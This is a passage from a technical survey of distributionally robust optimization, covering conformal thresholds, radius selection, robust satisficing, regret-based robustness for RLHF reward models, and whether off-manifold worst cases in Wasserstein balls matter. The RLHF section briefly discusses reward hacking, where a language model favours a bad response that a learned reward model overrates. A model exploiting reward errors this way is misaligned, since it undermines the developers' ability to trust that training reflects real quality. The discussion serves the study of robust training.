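*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats both methods as corrections to an empirical quantile. Suppose that there are 100 calibration scores and that 90% of future scores should fall below the threshold. For continuous scores, the 90th smallest score is too low in more than half of all samples. A conformal correction uses a higher rank. The 96th smallest score is high enough in at least 95% of samples, whatever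 the distribution of the scores. Wasserstein DRO instead keeps the rank and adds an amount that depends on the radius. For example, if the adversary can move every score by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst-case quantile is the empirical quantile plus $\varepsilon$.

Which correction is better depends on how densely the scores are spaced near the threshold. Where they are dense, moving up six ranks barely changes the value. In a sparse upper tail, the same six ranks can take the threshold far past the true quantile, which a well-chosen radius may avoid. Choosing that radius is difficult because a radius with a formal guarantee depends on properties of the unknown distribution, whereas the conformal rank does not. But the DRO threshold also works for every other distribution in the ball. Long and colleagues report results consistent with this analysis for image classification, multiple-choice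 question answering and predicting vehicle paths.

For a scalar score with no expected distribution shift, the conformal method is hard to improve on because its guarantee requires so few assumptions. DRO is more useful for choosing a decision, because a score threshold does not determine which decision to take.

### Learned centres and radii

The coverage argument at the start of this section holds for a ball centred on any distribution, not only the empirical one. Guo (2026) uses this in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, where one model predicts the nominal distribution, perhaps from information such as recent market volatility, and a second predicts the radius. If the resulting ball contains the true distribution with probability $1-\beta$, the robust value is a valid certificate, however poor the models are.

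A better forecast can permit a smaller ball. Guo shows that if the predicted distribution is closer to the truth than the empirical one in every possible data set, it never needs a larger radius. If it is closer in only 97% of data sets, this conclusion holds only when one accepts a failure probability of 8% for the forecast, compared with 5% for the empirical distribution. Solving the DRO problem also usually requires replacing a continuous forecast with a finite list of scenarios, so the radius must cover the forecast's error plus the error from this replacement.

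Guo corrects the predicted radius with split conformal calibration, which uses problems that played no part in fitting the models. For each problem, one can record how much the true distance exceeded the predicted radius. With 99 such problems and a 95% target, adding the 95th smallest excess to each new prediction gives the required coverage. This coverage is an average over problems, so the radius may still be too small for a recognizable type of hard problem if it is larger than necessary for the rest.

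The calibration problems must also be exchangeable with the new one, meaning that their order carries no information. Financial data that arrive over time often violate this condition, and splitting them at random would leak information about the future into the calibration. Outside simulations, nobody observes the true distribution behind a past problem, so the distance to it has to be estimated. Guo separately considers the weaker requirement that the certificate be valid for the particular task, which does not need the ball to contain the whole distribution.

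He tested the approach on newsvendor problems, simulated portfolios, shifted distributions and real financial data, including transaction costs for the portfolios. Calibration was reliable in the controlled settings, but the learned balls were not consistently smaller than the conventional ones and did not consistently lead to better decisions.

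## Choosing the radius when the distribution will change

Suppose 400 observations fall equally on the values 0, 1, 2 and 5. With a $\chi^2$ radius that covers sampling error, the upper bound on the mean is 2.18. With 40,000 observations in the same proportions, it is 2.02. If the probabilities of the four values later change to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the mean rises to 2.8, above both bounds. A radius of 0.2 would have covered this change, but no amount of data from the old distribution could have shown that the radius should be 0.2 rather than 0.02 or 2.

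The radius is now an assumption about how far the distribution will move, so Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep it fixed as the sample grows. More data still improve the estimate of the worst case over the fixed ball, at a rate that depends on the divergence. If $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$, the error shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ for $k\ge2$ but only like $N^{-1/3}$ for $k=1.5$, and no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. A smaller $k$ lets the adversary put more weight on rare, high losses, which are hard to estimate.

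### The smallest group to protect

We can make the assumption concrete by choosing the share $\alpha$ of the smallest group that needs protection. If $Q$ is the distribution within a group of share $\alpha$, the whole population is $P=\alpha Q+(1-\alpha)R$, where $R$ describes everyone else. Since probabilities under $R$ cannot be negative, $Q$ gives no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times its probability under $P$. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the largest expected loss among distributions that satisfy this cap, so it is at least the group's mean loss. It also bounds the mean loss of larger groups, which satisfy a tighter cap. In the running example, CVaR at level one half is 3.5, so no half of the population has a mean loss above 3.5.

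The bound doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group, so it covers every distribution that obeys the cap, even one made up only of a classifier's mistakes. This can make the bound loose. At $\alpha=0.1$, for example, an error rate of 10% gives a bound of 100%. The argument also assumes that the future population is part of the present one, so no choice of $\alpha$ covers customers unlike any in the data.

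Duchi and Namkoong extend the idea to other divergences. For $f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}$ with $k>1$, the worst-case loss is

$$\inf_\eta\left\{\eta+\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\Big(E_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)^{k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}\right\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Only losses above $\eta$ count, and a smaller $k$ puts more emphasis on the largest of them. CVaR is the limiting case with $k_*=1$. The worst case over any such ball is also an average of CVaRs at different levels, as if the adversary drew the size of the group at random. For the $\chi^2$ ball that gave a worst-case mean of 2.7, the adversary puts 60% on the whole population, 15% on its worst three quarters, 10% on its worst half and 15% on its worst quarter:

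$$0.60\cdot2+0.15\cdot2.67+0.10\cdot3.5+0.15\cdot5=2.7.$$

Converting a general radius into one group size is harder. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, prove that a $\chi^2$ ball of radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ protects every group if the smallest has share $\alpha$. A radius of $1/\alpha-1$ is enough. A group's density ratio is at most $1/\alpha$ and averages 1, so its square averages at most $1/\alpha$, and the $\chi^2$ divergence is that average minus 1. For $\alpha=0.1$, this reduces the radius from 81 to 9. Even the smaller ball gives a looser bound than CVaR. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$ in the running example, its worst-case mean is 3.87, compared with 3.5 for CVaR.

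Hashimoto and colleagues studied groups that shrink because a system serves them badly. Suppose two groups of users have the values −1 and 1, a service predicts one number $\theta$ for everyone, and a user with value $z$ stays with probability $e^{-(\theta-z)^2}$. If the groups are equal in size, ERM predicts 0 and treats them alike. If one group reaches 52%, the prediction moves slightly towards it, its members stay more often, and its share rises to about 52.2% in the next round and keeps growing. DRO can stop this if the worst-case loss is low enough in every round to keep each group's share above $\alpha$, although Hashimoto and colleagues admit that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

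In their simulated classification task, 1,000 new users per group arrived each round and existing users left in proportion to the error rate. Under ERM, accuracy for one group collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while under DRO it stayed near 80%. They also asked crowd workers to type tweets with an autocomplete system, then simulated user numbers from 1,000 survey responses. For tweets in African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decline for Standard American English. They still consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the group that the adversary constructs may not match the people who have historically faced discrimination.

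Other evidence is mixed. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, report good performance on unseen subpopulations when predicting wine quality, word similarity and recidivism. But outliers can undo this benefit, as in Zhai and colleagues' recidivism data. Knowing the smallest group's share does not help if most of the cases with the highest losses are mislabelled.

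### Distances between past environments

A retailer that has observed ten yearly changes in demand could measure the size of each and use the largest as the radius. If the changes are exchangeable, the next one has a one in eleven chance of exceeding this radius. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 past changes, even if every year has millions of sales records, because the relevant sample size is the number of changes.

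Measured distances also include sampling error, which can be large for Wasserstein distances in high dimensions. Comparing two random halves of one year's data roughly shows how much of a measured distance is noise. To get a finite KL or $\chi^2$ divergence between two samples of continuous outcomes, the retailer would usually have to bin the outcomes first.

Even an exact distance may not predict the loss, because it leaves out the direction of the change. Moving the input of a linear model with weights $(3,-4)$ by one unit changes the prediction by 5 in the direction $(0.6,-0.8)$ but by 0 in the direction $(0.8,0.6)$. In the running example, suppose the observation at 5 rises to 7.2 and the one at 0 falls to −1. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is 0.8, but the mean rises by only 0.3, so a radius of 0.3 would have covered the loss.

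One could therefore record, for each past change, the smallest radius at which the worst-case loss would have been at least as large as the loss that occurred. These radii are more relevant, but they depend on the decision and must be recomputed whenever it changes. Computing them also requires outcomes, and a developer often has only inputs for a new environment. Distances between inputs miss changes in how the outcome depends on the inputs. Such changes were the main cause of most of the accuracy drops that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined.

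### Held-out environments

A developer can choose the radius without estimating distances between distributions, by training at several radii and keeping the one with the lowest loss on environments left out of training. Ordinary cross-validation with random folds cannot replace this test. Its folds all come from one distribution, so it favours a radius suited to a distribution that does not change.

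In a simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 points and rotated the true class boundary before testing. With no rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. With a large rotation, the order of the methods was reversed, and the most robust setting they tried had the lowest loss. The training data were the same in every case, so choosing the better method would have required information about the rotation.

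If no other environments are available, Duchi and Namkoong suggest imitating them by sorting the data by outcome into five equal groups. They train on 80% of each group and choose the radius and divergence with the lowest loss on the worst of the five held-out parts. Another option is to tune on a small data set from a group known to fare worse than average. In their simulations, both heuristics protected the worst group well but moderately reduced average performance. Tuning on the small data set helped even with rare groups quite unlike the one it came from. Neither heuristic provides a guarantee for changes outside the chosen ball.

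Sorting by outcome uses no data from the target, but it assumes that future difficulties will resemble differences between high and low outcomes. Tuning on other hospitals or years assumes that the next one will differ in a similar way. With only two or three held-out hospitals or years, the selected radius may reflect their peculiarities. Tuning on labelled data from the target is safer, but then the developer could also train on those data, and a fair comparison would let ERM use them too.

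### Setting a limit on the loss

People often have a better idea of how much loss they can accept than of how far a distribution will move. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) defines the stability of a system as the smallest change in distribution that pushes its performance past a permitted threshold. Stability is therefore the radius at which the worst-case loss reaches the threshold. In the running example, a mean loss of 3 requires a $\chi^2$ divergence of $1^2/3.5=0.29$. Another decision, with losses of 1.8, 1.8, 2 and 3.2 in the same four cases, has a higher mean loss of 2.2 but is far more stable, because reaching 3 requires a divergence of 1.88.

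We can calculate a decision's stability from the data without forecasting how the distribution will change. We need a forecast to judge whether a stability of 0.29 is reassuring, but not to compare decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show that stability is harder to estimate for large deteriorations.

The threshold can also help in choosing a decision. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) caps the cost and looks for the decision with the largest Wasserstein radius within which the probability of violating a set of constraints stays below a limit. In its experiments, this gave decisions that were slightly more robust on new data than those found by fixing the radius and minimizing the violation probability.

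Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou (2022) introduced in *Robust Satisficing*, has no ball. The user sets a target $\tau$ at or above the lowest average loss on the data, and the method solves

$$\min_{x,\;k\ge0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_P[\ell(x,Z)]\le\tau+k\,W_1(P,\hat P_N)\ \text{ for every }P.$$

The number $k$, which they call fragility, limits how quickly the expected loss can exceed the target as the distribution moves away from the data. By the argument for the Wasserstein dual, the constraint is equivalent to $\frac1N\sum_i\varphi_k(z_i)\le\tau$. The computation is therefore about as hard as for DRO, with $k$ in place of the multiplier $\lambda$.

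Their lot-sizing example shows how the decisions can differ. Ten locations each need between 0 and 10 units. Stock costs 1 per unit in advance and 2 in an emergency, and the nominal demand is zero. When the uncertainty set contains all demands totalling at most 40 units, robust optimization orders nothing, because the demand might arise wherever the stock is not. With a Wasserstein ball, the best decision is to order nothing if the radius is below 50 and 10 units at every location if it is above 50. With a target cost of 20, robust satisficing orders 2 units at each location and has a fragility of 1.6.

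The two methods are nevertheless closely related. At a radius of exactly 50, ordering 2 units everywhere is one of many optimal DRO decisions, and satisficing selects that one. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, show that for linear models whose loss has a bounded slope, each target corresponds to a DRO radius that gives the same model. Wasserstein DRO also bounds the expected loss under distributions outside the ball. If the worst-case value is $V$ at radius $\varepsilon$, the dual implies $E_P[\ell]\le V+\lambda^*(W_1(P,\hat P_N)-\varepsilon)$ for every $P$. *Robust Satisficing* therefore overstates the difference from Wasserstein DRO when it contrasts its global constraint with a robust problem that sets no limit on losses outside the ball.

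The main advantage of satisficing is that users can interpret the target. A common choice is the ERM loss plus a percentage of it, although this adds nothing when a neural network fits its training data with zero loss. Li, Xu and Zhan also argue that satisficing is easier to tune. In a regression where the true weights changed from $(2,-1)$ to $(1.8,-0.9)$, the two methods had similar best results, but with settings up to 15% away from the best, the squared error rose as high as 0.30 for DRO and only 0.125 for satisficing. However, a 15% change in a radius is not comparable to a 15% change in a target, and both methods had an advantage in this test because the true weights shrank towards zero, as fitted weights do under a norm penalty.

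*Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites broader evidence from well-known data sets, where satisficing generally beat robust optimization when cross-validation was used to set the target for satisficing and the radius for robust optimization. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) applies satisficing to a monopolist's pricing problem. It solves the problem by first finding the worst case at each Wasserstein radius, so the computation still uses the radius, although the seller doesn't have to choose one.

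### Regret instead of loss

With a large radius, DRO can reject a good decision because of losses that no decision could avoid. Suppose decision A loses 2 in an ordinary year and 10 in a recession, while B loses 6 and 9. Once the ball includes the recession, DRO chooses B. The regret of a decision under $P$ is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any available decision under $P$. A's regret is 0 in an ordinary year and 1 in a recession, while B's is 4 and 0, so minimizing the worst-case regret selects A.

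Regret is usually harder to compute. The best decision changes with $P$, so the adversary has to maximize a convex function of $P$, which is hard in general. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this by treating each prompt separately. Let $\hat r_i$ be the learned reward for response $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability that the language model gives it. Their Wasserstein ball is centered on the learned reward, and for each prompt the adversary can change the rewards by at most $\delta$ in total.

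Under DRO, the adversary lowers the reward of the most probable response, so the model maximizes $\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$. To create regret, the adversary instead raises the reward of a good response that the model neglects, and the worst-case regret is

$$\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i .$$

The optimal policy gives each response except the best a probability of $\max(\hat r_i-t,0)/\delta$, where $t$ is a threshold that falls as $\delta$ grows, and the best response gets the rest. For three responses with learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities are:

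| $\delta$ | DRO | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.39, 0.06 |

At $\delta=6$, the DRO policy does not depend on the learned rewards at all, while the regret policy still favours the better responses. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the true rewards rank the responses in the same order as the learned ones, the regret policy is at least as good as the DRO policy for the same $\delta$. Reward hacking can violate this condition, since it often involves a bad response with a high learned reward. If the first response has a true reward of 1 instead of the learned 3, which is within the budget of 2, the DRO policy has an expected reward of 1.5 and the regret policy only 1.25.

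A language model has too many possible responses to list, and its parameters affect all prompts at once, so the practical algorithm is approximate. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and adds a bonus to the reward of those that score well relative to their current probability. It then does an ordinary update with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares responses within each group. The budget $\delta$ grows with the KL divergence between the current model and the initial one, because the reward model is probably less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

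The researchers tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters, using a separate "gold" reward model as the judge. The learned reward agreed with this judge on 85.7% of comparisons. These are the highest gold rewards during training, relative to the initial model and averaged over five runs:

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 32.5 |
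| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 33.3 |

DRO did worse than both standard methods, which have no protection against errors in the reward. The best regret method scored 0.64 higher at nearly the same KL divergence, so distance from the initial model is a poor guide to quality on its own. The choice of objective only partly explains these results, since the simpler regret method also did worse than GRPO.

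The gold model never supplied a training reward, but Wang, Liu and Blanchet used it to calibrate the initial budget and tune other settings, so their method had information about the target. They also used the gold model as the judge in place of people. A developer without such a model would need new human ratings to set $\delta$ in the same way.

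## What it means for a worst case to leave the data distribution

A radius limits how much the adversary can change the data but does not determine where the changed data end up. Critics of Wasserstein balls often call the resulting points unrealistic, which can mean several things. One of these meanings applies to all new data, while the others depend on the model, the transport cost and the shape of the data.

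### Unseen, impossible, off the manifold or mislabelled

Take a collection of handwritten digits, each stored as 784 pixels with a label. A worst-case distribution can depart from it in at least four ways:

| Departure | Example | Possible in a KL or $\chi^2$ ball? | Possible in a Wasserstein ball? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the sample | A 5 written by someone new | No | Yes |
| Outside the true support | A 5 with a grey pixel in a corner that is always black | No | Yes, unless the modeller excludes it |
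| Off the data manifold | A 5 covered in faint static | No | Yes |
| Wrong label | A 6 labelled as a 5 | Only if the data already contain it | Yes |

A worst case can harmlessly include points outside the sample. If the data come from a continuous distribution, a new observation matches an old one with probability zero, so a rule against unseen points would also exclude all future data.

Points outside the true support cannot occur, even if they look ordinary. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give the example of background pixels that have the same value in every image. Changing one of them even slightly produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution. A modeller who knows about such a constraint can impose it on the set of possible outcomes, just as one would exclude negative demand.

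The support and the data manifold can differ. A digit slanted at 60 degrees may lie on the manifold but outside the support, if nobody writes that way. If the scanner adds a little normally distributed noise to every pixel, the support becomes all of pixel space, including pure static. People who object to off-manifold points therefore usually mean that such points are extremely unlikely rather than impossible.

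A perturbed image can stay on the manifold and still no longer match its label. Stutz and colleagues therefore count such an image as a valid adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable one for it. If the perturbation has turned a 5 into a 6, a classifier that answers 6 is right, and training it to answer 5 does harm. An infinite transport cost for changing labels does not prevent this, because the adversary can keep the label and move the image until the label is wrong.

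In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, Liu, Wu and colleagues argue that unrealistic distributions must violate the true relationship between inputs and labels. This is too strong, since adding faint static to an image of a 5 moves it off the data manifold, but people would still read it as a 5. A distribution can also violate that relationship while staying on the manifold, as when the worst case in a divergence ball puts large weights on mislabelled observations.

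### Small masses moved very far

Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, raise a different objection, about the spread of the whole distribution. They object that a ball of order $p=1$ may contain "overly-disperse distributions" that look too different from the data, because $W_1$ depends only on the average distance moved. For any convex loss with bounded slope and unrestricted outcomes, moving a tiny share of the mass very far can therefore produce a near-worst case, as seen earlier.

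Other ambiguity sets can be worse in this respect. Gao and Kleywegt note that in a ball based on KL divergence with its arguments swapped, the mass that the adversary may place on new points does not depend on how extreme those points are. In a $W_1$ ball, the most mass the adversary can move is inversely proportional to the distance the mass is moved.

A distant point can also be realistic. Stock returns may have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite, and a small chance of a huge loss is then part of the true distribution. Li and Mao want the ball to include such distributions, so they reject the simple remedy of raising the Wasserstein order $p$. When $p\ge2$, a ball of any finite radius around a finite sample contains no distribution with infinite variance.

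The effect of the distant masses depends on the loss. For the loss $z$, $W_1$ and $W_\infty$ give the same worst-case mean, so being able to move mass far away makes no difference. With the logistic loss, it can make the worst case much larger. Suppose a linear classifier has a weight vector of norm 1 and the only observation has a margin of 3, so its loss is about 0.05. With a radius of 0.5, the $W_\infty$ ball allows the observation to move by 0.5, which raises the loss to 0.08. The $W_1$ ball also allows a tiny share of its mass to move very far, which brings the expected loss close to 0.55.

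Li and Mao propose replacing the average distance moved with its CVaR, the average over the share of the mass that moves farthest. For convex losses with bounded slope and unrestricted outcomes, the worst-case value is then the larger of the values for a $W_\infty$ ball and a $W_1$ ball. If the share is 10% and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the radii are 0.5 for $W_\infty$ and 0.05 for $W_1$. In the logistic example, the two values are 0.08 and 0.10, so the adversary still does best by moving a tiny mass far away. With a share of 5%, the $W_1$ value falls to 0.07, below the $W_\infty$ value, so the worst case moves the whole observation by 0.5.

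The new ball still contains heavy-tailed distributions, but only at a smaller scale. Li and Mao illustrate this with Pareto distributions around a single observation at 0, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. When the tail exponent is 1.5, so that the variance is infinite, the probability of a value above 1 can be at most about 1% in the $W_1$ ball. In the new ball, it can be at most about 0.006% when the CVaR covers the farthest-moving 1% of the mass.

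This change limits movement equally in every direction. It still allows a slight change to a background pixel, which is a very short move to a point the data distribution cannot produce.

### Random directions in high dimensions

Suppose that images with 784 pixels lie exactly on a flat 20-dimensional subspace, and that the gradient of the loss at some image points in a random direction. We can rotate the axes so that the first 20 span the subspace. By symmetry, each of the 784 coordinates of the gradient has the same expected squared size, so the expected share of its squared length off the subspace is

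$$1-\frac{20}{784}\approx 97\%.$$

With a Euclidean transport cost and a small radius, the adversary raises the loss most by moving the image along the gradient, and nearly all of that movement takes the image off the subspace. A move of the same length within the subspace could raise the loss only about $\sqrt{20/784}=16\%$ as much.

Real images do not fit a flat subspace this small. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) report in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that capturing 90% of the variance in MNIST takes 86 dimensions, and capturing 95% takes 153. But even with 153 dimensions, a random gradient would have about 80% of its squared length outside the subspace.

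Training may leave part of a model's gradient random. Melamed and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, in which training adjusts only the weights between the inputs and the hidden units, starting from random normal values. Each step of gradient descent changes a unit's weight vector by a combination of training inputs, all of which lie on the subspace. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts.

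If an image has 784 pixels, the data lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, and half the hidden units are active, their theorem implies that the gradient's component off the subspace almost certainly has length at least 0.49. An image with pixel values around 1 has length about 28. Moving it by a tenth of that length in the worst off-subspace direction would, to first order, change the network's output by more than 1, which may be enough to change the predicted class.

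They also prove that moving in a single direction off the subspace can flip the prediction for any data point, though the required distance varies. The proof requires many more dimensions off the subspace than hidden units. With 764 such dimensions, its condition holds for at most three hidden units, so the theorem does not cover networks of realistic size. An experiment with a deeper network, using random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, gives some support to the broader idea. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made it harder to change predictions by moving off the data's subspace, but had almost no effect on how hard it was to change them by moving within it.

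Penalizing the squared weights also helps, because it shrinks the untrained, off-subspace part by a constant factor at every step. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the factor is 0.999, and less than 1% of that part remains after 5,000 steps.

### Linear models with a Euclidean cost

For a linear model, Wasserstein DRO already includes a penalty with this effect. When the adversary can change inputs but not labels, and the cost is Euclidean, DRO adds $\varepsilon\|w\|$ to the training objective for the losses discussed earlier. Split the weight vector into a part $w_S$ on the data's subspace and a part $w_\perp$ perpendicular to it. For every input $v$ on the subspace,

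$$w\cdot v=w_S\cdot v,\qquad\text{while}\qquad \|w\|^2=\|w_S\|^2+\|w_\perp\|^2 .$$

Removing $w_\perp$ leaves every prediction on the data unchanged and reduces the penalty, so the trained model has $w_\perp=0$. For a linear model with a Euclidean cost, the most damaging direction is $w$ or $-w$, so after training the worst case moves inputs along the subspace. None of the perturbation's squared length is now off the subspace, compared with 97% for random weights.

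The argument needs either a subspace that passes through the origin or an unpenalized intercept. Some software represents the intercept as the weight on an extra input that equals 1 in all real data. If the adversary can change this input too, its value in the worst case will usually differ from 1.

A perturbed point can stay on the subspace and still have the wrong response. Suppose the true response is $0.8v_1+0.4v_2$, the model has learned these weights, and one observation has input $(2,1)$ and response 2. Moving this input outward by 0.5 along the line through the origin and $(2,1)$ raises the true response to about 2.45, but the adversary leaves the recorded response at 2.

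The violation is more direct if the adversary can also change the response. For quantile regression, Zhang and colleagues show that every worst-case perturbation lies along a direction that attains the dual norm of $(-w,1)$. With a Euclidean cost, this direction is $(-w,1)$ itself or its opposite. If the model is correct, this direction is perpendicular to the plane containing all the true pairs of inputs and responses, so the adversary moves data off that plane by the shortest route.

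### Other ways to measure a change

Adversarial training on images often limits the largest change in any pixel instead of the Euclidean length. The penalty is then the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose that all inputs lie on the line through $(2,1)$ and that fitting them requires a prediction of 2 at that point. Two weight vectors that do this are:

| Weights | On the line? | Euclidean length | Sum of absolute weights |
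|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.8,\,0.4)$ | Yes | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| $(1,\,0)$ | No | 1 | 1 |

The two weight vectors give identical predictions everywhere on the line. A Euclidean cost favours the first, but a cost based on the largest change favours the second, so with that cost the trained weights no longer lie on the line.

In *When is there a representer theorem?*, Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil (2008) prove that, for differentiable penalties in two or more dimensions, some optimal weight vector is guaranteed to be a combination of the inputs only if the penalty is a nondecreasing function of Euclidean length. This guarantee requires that adding a vector perpendicular to the weights never lowers the penalty. The sum of absolute weights doesn't meet this requirement, because the step from $(0.8,0.4)$ to $(1,0)$ is perpendicular to $(0.8,0.4)$ and lowers the sum from 1.2 to 1.

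However, this result is about the weights and does not imply that the worst-case inputs must leave the line. With weights $(1,0)$, only the first coordinate of a move affects the prediction. The moves $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ all leave the line, while $(1,0.5)$ stays on it. Each has a largest coordinate change of 1 and raises the prediction by 1, so all four are equally good for the adversary.

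The same is true for flat data in any number of dimensions and for any norm. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, a linear function on a subspace can be extended to the whole space without becoming steeper. Minimizing the norm penalty gives such an extension, so an adversary confined to the subspace could do as much damage as one free to leave it. With the weights $(0.8,0.4)$, the move $(1,1)$ would raise the prediction by 1.2, while the best move along the line would raise it by only 1. Training gives the weights $(1,0)$ instead, which removes the advantage of leaving the line.

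When several moves are equally bad, the algorithm determines which one a developer sees. A common attack changes each coordinate by the full amount in the direction of its gradient's sign and leaves coordinates with zero gradient unchanged. In the example, it would choose $(1,0)$, which leaves the line. If the norm's unit ball has no flat sides, there is only one worst move. For instance, when the cost is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes, the best weights are $(8/9,\,2/9)$. These weights again do not lie on the line, but the only worst-case direction runs along it.

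### Short cuts across curved data

These results for linear models depend on the data being flat. If the data instead lie on a 350° arc of a circle with radius 1, they span the whole plane, so a penalty cannot remove any part of the weight vector without changing predictions on the data. A horizontal weight vector is tangent to the arc at the top of the circle and perpendicular to it at the left. Averaged over the arc, about half of the vector's squared length is perpendicular to the arc.

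For short moves, gentle curvature on its own matters little. A step of 0.1 along the tangent ends only 0.005 from the circle, and a step of 0.5 ends 0.12 from it. The greater danger is that distant parts of the data may nearly touch. The two tips of the arc are

$$2\sin 5^\circ\approx0.17$$

apart in a straight line, but the distance between them along the arc is $350\pi/180\approx6.1$.

Suppose the class changes halfway along the arc, so that the tips belong to different classes. With a $W_\infty$ radius of 0.09, the adversary can move an observation from each tip to the same point in the gap, where no classifier can be right about both. With a radius of 0.18, it can move an observation from one tip to the other. The new point lies on the manifold and inside the support, but it has the wrong label. Under $W_1$, moving one of 100 observations across the gap requires a radius of only 0.0017.

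Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a straight transport path that leaves the data manifold. DRO evaluates the loss only at the destination, so the path does no harm. The harm comes from destinations in the gap between the manifold's two tips, and from a transport cost that is low between the tips because they are close in a straight line. Measuring distance along the data would make that cost 35 times as high.

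Restricting the set of possible outcomes helps less here than it did for demand or background pixels. The convex programs of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn require this set to be convex, and the smallest convex set containing the arc also contains the gap and almost all of the disc inside the circle. Likewise, a convex set containing two photographs must contain every blend of them.

For small moves, the adversary gains by leaving the manifold only if the loss rises faster per unit of transport cost off the manifold than along it. Ordinary training on data from a flat manifold does not control the slope off the manifold, so a network can keep the slope set by its random starting weights. In a linear model, the norm penalty reduces that slope until the adversary no longer gains by leaving. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when small off-manifold perturbations exist for curved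 data, and they do not extend their theorems to deeper networks or other norms.

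## Whether off-manifold worst cases are a defect

The objection that the worst case in a Wasserstein ball is unrealistic combines four claims:

1. Real data lie near a low-dimensional set.
2. The worst case in the ball lies off that set.
3. Inputs off the set will not occur in use.
4. Guarding against them makes a model worse on the inputs that will occur.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. If off-manifold inputs do occur, the model needs protection against them, and if that protection does not worsen performance on other inputs, it does no harm.

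Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers attack a classifier by searching for a small perturbation that makes its answer wrong. The usual defence, adversarial training, is DRO with a $W_\infty$ ball. Some methods guarantee that a classifier's answer will stay the same under every perturbation up to a certain size. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) objects that such guarantees largely cover perturbations "that are not seen in reality".

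### How many dimensions images have

The first claim is well supported, although estimates of the dimension vary a lot. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. One of their measures was the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j v_j\big)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2},$$

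where $v_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. It equals the number of directions if all the variances are the same. For the images of a single class it was about 10, and a method based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours gave about 20. For ImageNet photographs, with 150,528 values each, the participation ratio was about 20.

Data with a low ratio can still extend slightly in every direction. If one direction has variance 1 and the other 3,071 each have variance 0.0001, for example, the ratio is 1.7.

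Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide another estimate of the manifold's dimension. If normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to data on a $d$-dimensional manifold in $D$-dimensional space, the density of the noisy data at a point on the manifold is proportional to $\sigma^{d-D}$ for small $\sigma$. For data on a line in a plane, for example, halving the noise doubles the density. So the rate at which the model's density changes with the noise reveals $d$. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, credit this estimator to Kamkari and coauthors, whose proof covered only flat manifolds.

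Diffusion-based estimates can be much higher than the others. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 66 dimensions for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9, and notes that an older likelihood-based method gave estimates that were far too low. Handwritten digits are hardly more varied than colour photographs, so these methods probably measure different things. Diffusion models also do not learn the density at zero noise, and *Energy Matching* (2025), which proposes a competing method, argues that their estimates become unreliable on the manifold.

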